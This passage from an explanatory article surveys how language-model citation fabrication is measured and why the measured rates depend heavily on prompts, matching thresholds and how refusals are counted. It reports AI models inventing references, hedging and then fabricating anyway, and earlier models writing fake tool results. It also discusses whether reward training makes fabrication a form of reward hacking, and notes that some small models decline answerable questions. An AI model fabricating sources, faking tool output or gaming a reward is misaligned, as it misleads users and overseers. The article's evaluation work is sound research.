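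Both additions are real text from the email, so they would pass a check that each entry occurs in the source. Of all the extra entries, 46.6% pass this check. The program labelled 29.5% of the extra entries as invented, but only 69% of those labels were correct, and correcting for the program's errors lowered the share to 23.4%. Most of the extra entries were therefore real text of the wrong kind, which a count of fabricated items would leave out.

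## What does a fabrication rate say about a model's honesty?

A high fabrication rate does not by itself show that a model is dishonest, because an invented reference can be an honest mistake. The rate also depends on what the researchers asked for, how they matched the items and how they counted refusals.

### Rates from 2023 to 2026

Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were wholly fabricated, as M. Z. Naser reports in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Linardon and colleagues (2025), whom Naser also cites, found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

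The fabrication rate varies with the task as well as the topic. In *This Reference Does Not Exist*, Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024) gave GPT-4 three tasks that each called for ten citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the first page of Google Scholar results had no exact match for its title. GPT-4 fabricated 34% of its citations when it listed papers to cite, 28% when it wrote a related-work section, and 62.5% when it rewrote a paper's discussion section to include citations.

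Xu and colleagues tested thirteen models from late 2024 and 2025. Across 40 areas of computer science, the share of invalid citations ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released up to May 2026, without web search. In each prompt, the model had to supply the one reference missing from a biomedical passage. In 35.3% of their responses, the five models first released in 2026 gave a title that matched no paper, and in 31.8% they gave a reference that was correct in every field. For all 26 models together, the figures were 55.4% and 14.9%. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had itself been a fabrication, so there was no original to find,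 but any existing paper counted as real, whether or not it supported the passage.

Tests with web search have used different tasks, so their rates aren't comparable with the 35.3%. Rao and colleagues counted invented web links, and Rao and Callison-Burch named a real paper in every prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 2026 models, returned a fully correct entry for 53.0% of the papers, but for only 28.8% of those published in 2025 and 2026.

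### The request and the answer format

Xu and colleagues told the models to give "exactly" 10, 20 or 30 references, and forbade empty lists, explanations and apologies. The fabrication rate did not vary consistently with the length of the list, but no version of the prompt allowed fewer references than requested.

*Depth and Autonomy* (2025) shows that explicitly offering a model the option to abstain can sharply reduce fabrication. In one test, a model asked to list pieces of evidence made them up. It gave an average of 5.3 items over 50 runs when allowed to list 0 to 10, and 7.4 when the range was 1 to 10. With an explicit option to abstain, the averages fell to zero and 0.16. The first range already allowed the model to list nothing, so that permission alone doesn't explain the drop.

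Leaving out unreadable answers can change which model looks better. In Xu and colleagues' test, 78.6% of UI-TARS's readable citations were invalid, compared with 80.0% of Grok 4 Fast's. But only 48.75% of UI-TARS's answers were readable, while 99% of Grok's were, so Grok gave more than twice as many valid citations per citation requested.

The average rate also varied by field, from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. Poor coverage in the databases explains little of this, because 98% of the flags the researchers checked by hand were right. The prompt may explain some of it. Grok's rate in artificial intelligence was 100%, and most of its titles there were assembled from example papers in the prompt. Naser found that asking for "recent and influential" references instead of "seminal and foundational" ones raised the rate by 12 to 24 percentage points for all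 ten models tested.

Two tests of the same models can therefore give very different results. DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 14.2% in Xu and colleagues' test and 28.9% in Naser's, while Llama 4 Maverick's rates were 45.8% and 33.5%. The gap between the two models was 32 percentage points in the first test and 5 in the second.

### References dated 2025

The 98.75% rate that Xu and colleagues found for citations dated 2025 depends heavily on training cutoffs, the dates when the models' training data end. OpenAI gives October 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5, so without a working search tool the model could hardly know any paper from 2025.

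The figure overstates how often the models fabricate, because they chose the dates themselves. Suppose a model with a 2024 cutoff lists 1,000 references, 50 of them invented, and the only ten dated 2025 are all invented. Its fabrication rate for 2025 is 100%, but its overall rate is 5%. A high rate for 2025 shows that the model sometimes attaches recent dates to invented works, but not how often it invents works.

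Indexing delay probably plays a smaller part. Three of the 400 flags that Xu and colleagues checked were on poorly indexed works, which suggests about 1,250 such works among all 166,876 flags. If a tenth of the flags were on citations dated 2025, and those included all 1,250 works, the rate for 2025 would fall to about 91%. With the highest share of poorly indexed works compatible with the sample, it would still be about 77%. Repeating the search a year later would give a better estimate, because late records would have appeared by then.

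Web search reduces the cutoff problem but doesn't remove it. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, models got 92.7% of fields right for well-known papers and 65.0% for recent ones, even though they searched for nearly all of the recent ones. The drop varied by model. For recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of the fields right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 54.7%.

### How the rules can reverse a ranking

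Naser scores each citation out of 100 against the closest database record, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The fraction of the 60 title points awarded is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Citations scoring 80 or more count as real. A real title with the right year and entirely invented authors scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, so it counts as real. A correct reference that leaves out a subtitle containing half the title's words scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70, so it counts as hallucinated.

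Naser also gives the rates for a threshold of 65.

| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |

GPT-5-nano does better than Llama 4 Maverick by 10 points under the stricter rule and worse by 6 under the looser one. Naser's table shows GPT-5-nano dropping from second place to fifth, although the text describes the top three models as unaffected by the threshold. The looser rule is probably more accurate for this pair, because when Naser used a model with web search to check 75 citations scoring between 65 and 79, it classified 71 as real.

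A stricter definition has a similar effect in Topaz and colleagues' test of 26 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of its references, the lowest rate among the models that rarely declined, which included Claude Opus 4.6. But if any wrong field counts as a failure, Sonnet 4.5 failed in 80.1% of its responses and Opus 4.6 in 45.4%. The main difference was in author names. Among the real papers each model cited with a working identifier, Sonnet 4.5 named the authors correctly for 28.7% and Opus 4.6 for 78.7%.

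Refusals complicate rankings further. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, share of all responses | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Fabricated, share of references given | 21.3% | 13.0–13.4% |
| Title of a real paper, share of all responses | 37.7% | at least 84% |

Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models if refusals count as responses, but a rate well above Sonnet 4.5's if they don't. Churilov found that models' rankings for hallucinated software packages also depend on how the rate is calculated. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest hallucination rate of five models per package named (5.02%) and the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts.

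### Error and dishonesty

Suppose a model lists a paper that doesn't exist. If nothing in the model distinguishes this paper from real ones, listing it is an error. If the model has some evidence that the paper doesn't exist and adds a warning, the reference is still fabricated, but the reader knows to check it. The model is dishonest only if it presents the paper as real despite having reason to doubt it. Each case adds one to the fabrication count, so the count can't distinguish them.

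A fabrication rate alone doesn't show whether a model is honest, and the answer format can remove the evidence needed to judge that. Xu and colleagues required the models they tested to return only structured data, so a model that followed the instructions had no way to express doubt about a reference.

When models can add warnings, some do so and then fabricate anyway. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models programming tasks that were impossible or involved things that don't exist. The two oldest models hedged in 4% of their hallucinations, and the three models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged in 29%. A hedged answer is less misleading than a confident one, but it shows that the model had some sign of a problem before it continued.

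### Asking again about the same reference

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether models contain information indicating that the references they generate are made up. They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and labelled a title as hallucinated if an exact search on Bing found nothing. The hallucination rate was 46.8% for GPT-4 and between 59.6% and 76.7% for the others.

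They then questioned the same model about each title in separate sessions. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the paper exists and used the share of "yes" answers as a confidence score. In the indirect method, they asked three times who wrote the paper and measured how far the lists of authors agreed. A model should name the same people each time if it has seen the paper, but it will probably make up different authors each time if the title is invented.

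The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For GPT-4, the indirect method reached 0.878 and the best direct question 0.887, and combining the methods did better still. The methods worked poorly for the smallest Llama 2 model.

Both kinds of error occur. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and credited it to Hillier and Lieberman all three times, because they wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Conversely, a model may have learned a real title but not its authors, so its answers about who wrote it vary.

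Agrawal and colleagues put "know" in quotation marks when they describe their result. Their result shows that further questions can often draw out information that separates real titles from invented ones, but not that the model used this information, or could have used it, while writing the list. Researchers would have to establish that before counting inconsistent answers as evidence of dishonesty.

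Researchers can also look inside a model. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on true and false general statements. The probe separated these statements well, but on citations written by the same model, Tülu 3 8B, its AUC was 0.434, no better than chance. A second probe, trained on citations, reached 0.886 on citations from other questions. Measures of question difficulty predicted almost nothing, so difficulty doesn't explain the result.

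Naboulsi concludes only that the activations contain a signal correlated with fabrication, not that the model knows a citation is fake. The probe may partly be detecting what invented citations look like. In Naser's audit, a classifier that saw only the text of each citation, including its year and number of authors, reached an AUC of 0.876. That result and Naboulsi's come from different models and citations, so an evaluator could test this explanation by comparing the probe with a text classifier on the same citations.

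### Giving the model a way to decline

Another test is to tell the model that it may decline and see whether it still invents items. When Naboulsi added a line saying that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from about two thirds to 32%. This shows that the models could produce fewer citations when prompted this way, but not that they knew which ones to leave out.

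Suppose a model gives 100 references, 60 of them invented, and leaves out 50 of them when allowed to decline. If it drops references at random, about 30 of the remaining 50 are invented and the fabrication rate is still about 60%. If 45 of the 50 it drops are invented, the rate falls to 30%. Only the second result suggests that the model can tell its inventions from real works.

*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that searches a local library of papers, measures this more directly. One set of questions concerns papers that don't exist, so any DOI in the answer is fabricated and the evaluator needs no matching rule. Another set asks 50 questions twice, once with the source papers in the library and once without them. A model that declines only when the paper is missing does well on both versions, while one that always declines fails the version with the papers present.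 The evaluators switch off web access so the model can't find the removed papers online.

Abstention also depends on wording. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that didn't settle a claim. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often when the user insisted the claim was true, while Google's Gemma abstained 32 points less often when an earlier assistant message had stated the claim confidently. Differences this large could easily reverse a comparison of two models tested with different prompts.

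A model may also decline the wrong questions. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) found that some small models choose "unknown" even on questions they can answer when that option isn't offered. It cites a study in which large models filled in forms from medical records. The models declined in 1% of cases, and seldom on the questions they most often got wrong.

### Honesty tests in system cards

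Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the company's tests of the model, includes assessments of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists that model's main scores. Mythos Preview correctly answered 60.1% of the questions in a hard factual test and scored 80.0% for honesty on questions with false premises. It scored 93.8% on prompts that lacked necessary context and 95.4% on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives when asked neutrally.

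These scores don't count invented references, so they don't involve a rule for matching citations. MASK fits the definition of dishonesty above better than a fabrication rate does, because it compares a model's statement with separate evidence of what the model would otherwise answer. But a model could score well on MASK and still garble references it has only partly memorized.

The test with missing context resembles *MuninAI*'s questions about non-existent papers, because the evaluator knows in advance that the material isn't there. The summary also reports that earlier Claude models often wrote fake results for tools they didn't have, whereas Mythos Preview answered that it lacked the tool. An evaluator can identify these fake results without searching a registry.

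### Rewarding citations that pass a check

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. If the judges favor answers with sources but don't check them, an invented citation earns as much reward as a real one. Naboulsi asks whether fabrication is therefore a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

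The study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had further training. It measured the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Models | Question alone | At least two citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking the trained models for a longer answer, without mentioning citations, gave a rate of about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the rise to 73.7%. The number of citations explains part of it. If 45% of citations were fabricated, independently of one another, 45% of answers with one citation would contain a fabrication, but about 70% of answers with two would. When Naboulsi repeated the analysis with 15 models and controlled for the number of citations, the effect was much smaller but still present.

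The rates also depend on how citations are matched to database records. Naboulsi's planned procedure accepted every citation that the databases had confirmed, and it gave a fabrication rate of 57.2% for the trained models. Re-examining the confirmed citations that seemed doubtful raised the rate to 73.7%.

Several results are hard to explain as reward hacking. Most of the increase in fabrication appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most for real but obscure works, and it didn't. The base models often gave no citations, which kept their fabrication rates low, so the trained models may just be better at following an instruction to cite.

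Naboulsi showed that a careless judge would reward the behaviour. A simple model given only surface features of the citations, such as their number, preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. That share fell to 79% among pairs whose answers differed by at most one citation, but some of those pairs still compared an answer with one citation to an answer with none.

A developer could instead reward citations that pass an automatic check. Suppose a citation earns 1 point if it passes and loses c points if the checker flags it, while leaving it out earns nothing. If the citation has a probability p of being real, its chance of passing is

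s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

where a and b are the checker's missed-link and false-link rates. Including the citation pays on average if s is greater than c/(1 + c). Without a penalty (c = 0), it always pays to include one. With a penalty of 1 point, a = 1% and b = 30%, it pays whenever p exceeds 29%, so the reward favours citations that are up to 71% likely to be invented. Raising the penalty to 3 points moves the limit to 65%.

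Training may also raise b, because it rewards the inventions that pass the check most often. If the checker compares only titles, those would be real titles with false authors. An evaluator would then need a different check to measure the result, as with the link-checking tool that Rao and colleagues gave to models.

Even a perfect existence check doesn't reward a model for choosing relevant works, so a model could get a perfect score by citing the same few famous papers in every answer. A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, even genuine quotations often didn't fully support the claims beside them. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the procedure recorded no such cases, so the study can't show whether training shifts errors toward this kind.

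Naboulsi thinks that proving the reward for citations causes fabrication requires varying that reward during training, which no published experiment seems to have done. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a design that could be adapted for this. It scores the same answers with the judge that gave the rewards in training and with a panel of three stronger models that must all agree. If the training judge's score rises but the panel's doesn't, the trained model is exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

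Researchers could train three copies of a model, one with a check of each citation's title, one with a check of the full record, and one with a further check that the cited work supports the claim. People would then examine a random sample of citations from each copy. The researchers would need to report the number of citations per answer along with the shares that are invented and unsupported, because a copy that learned to cite less could lower both shares without becoming more reliable on the claims that need a source.
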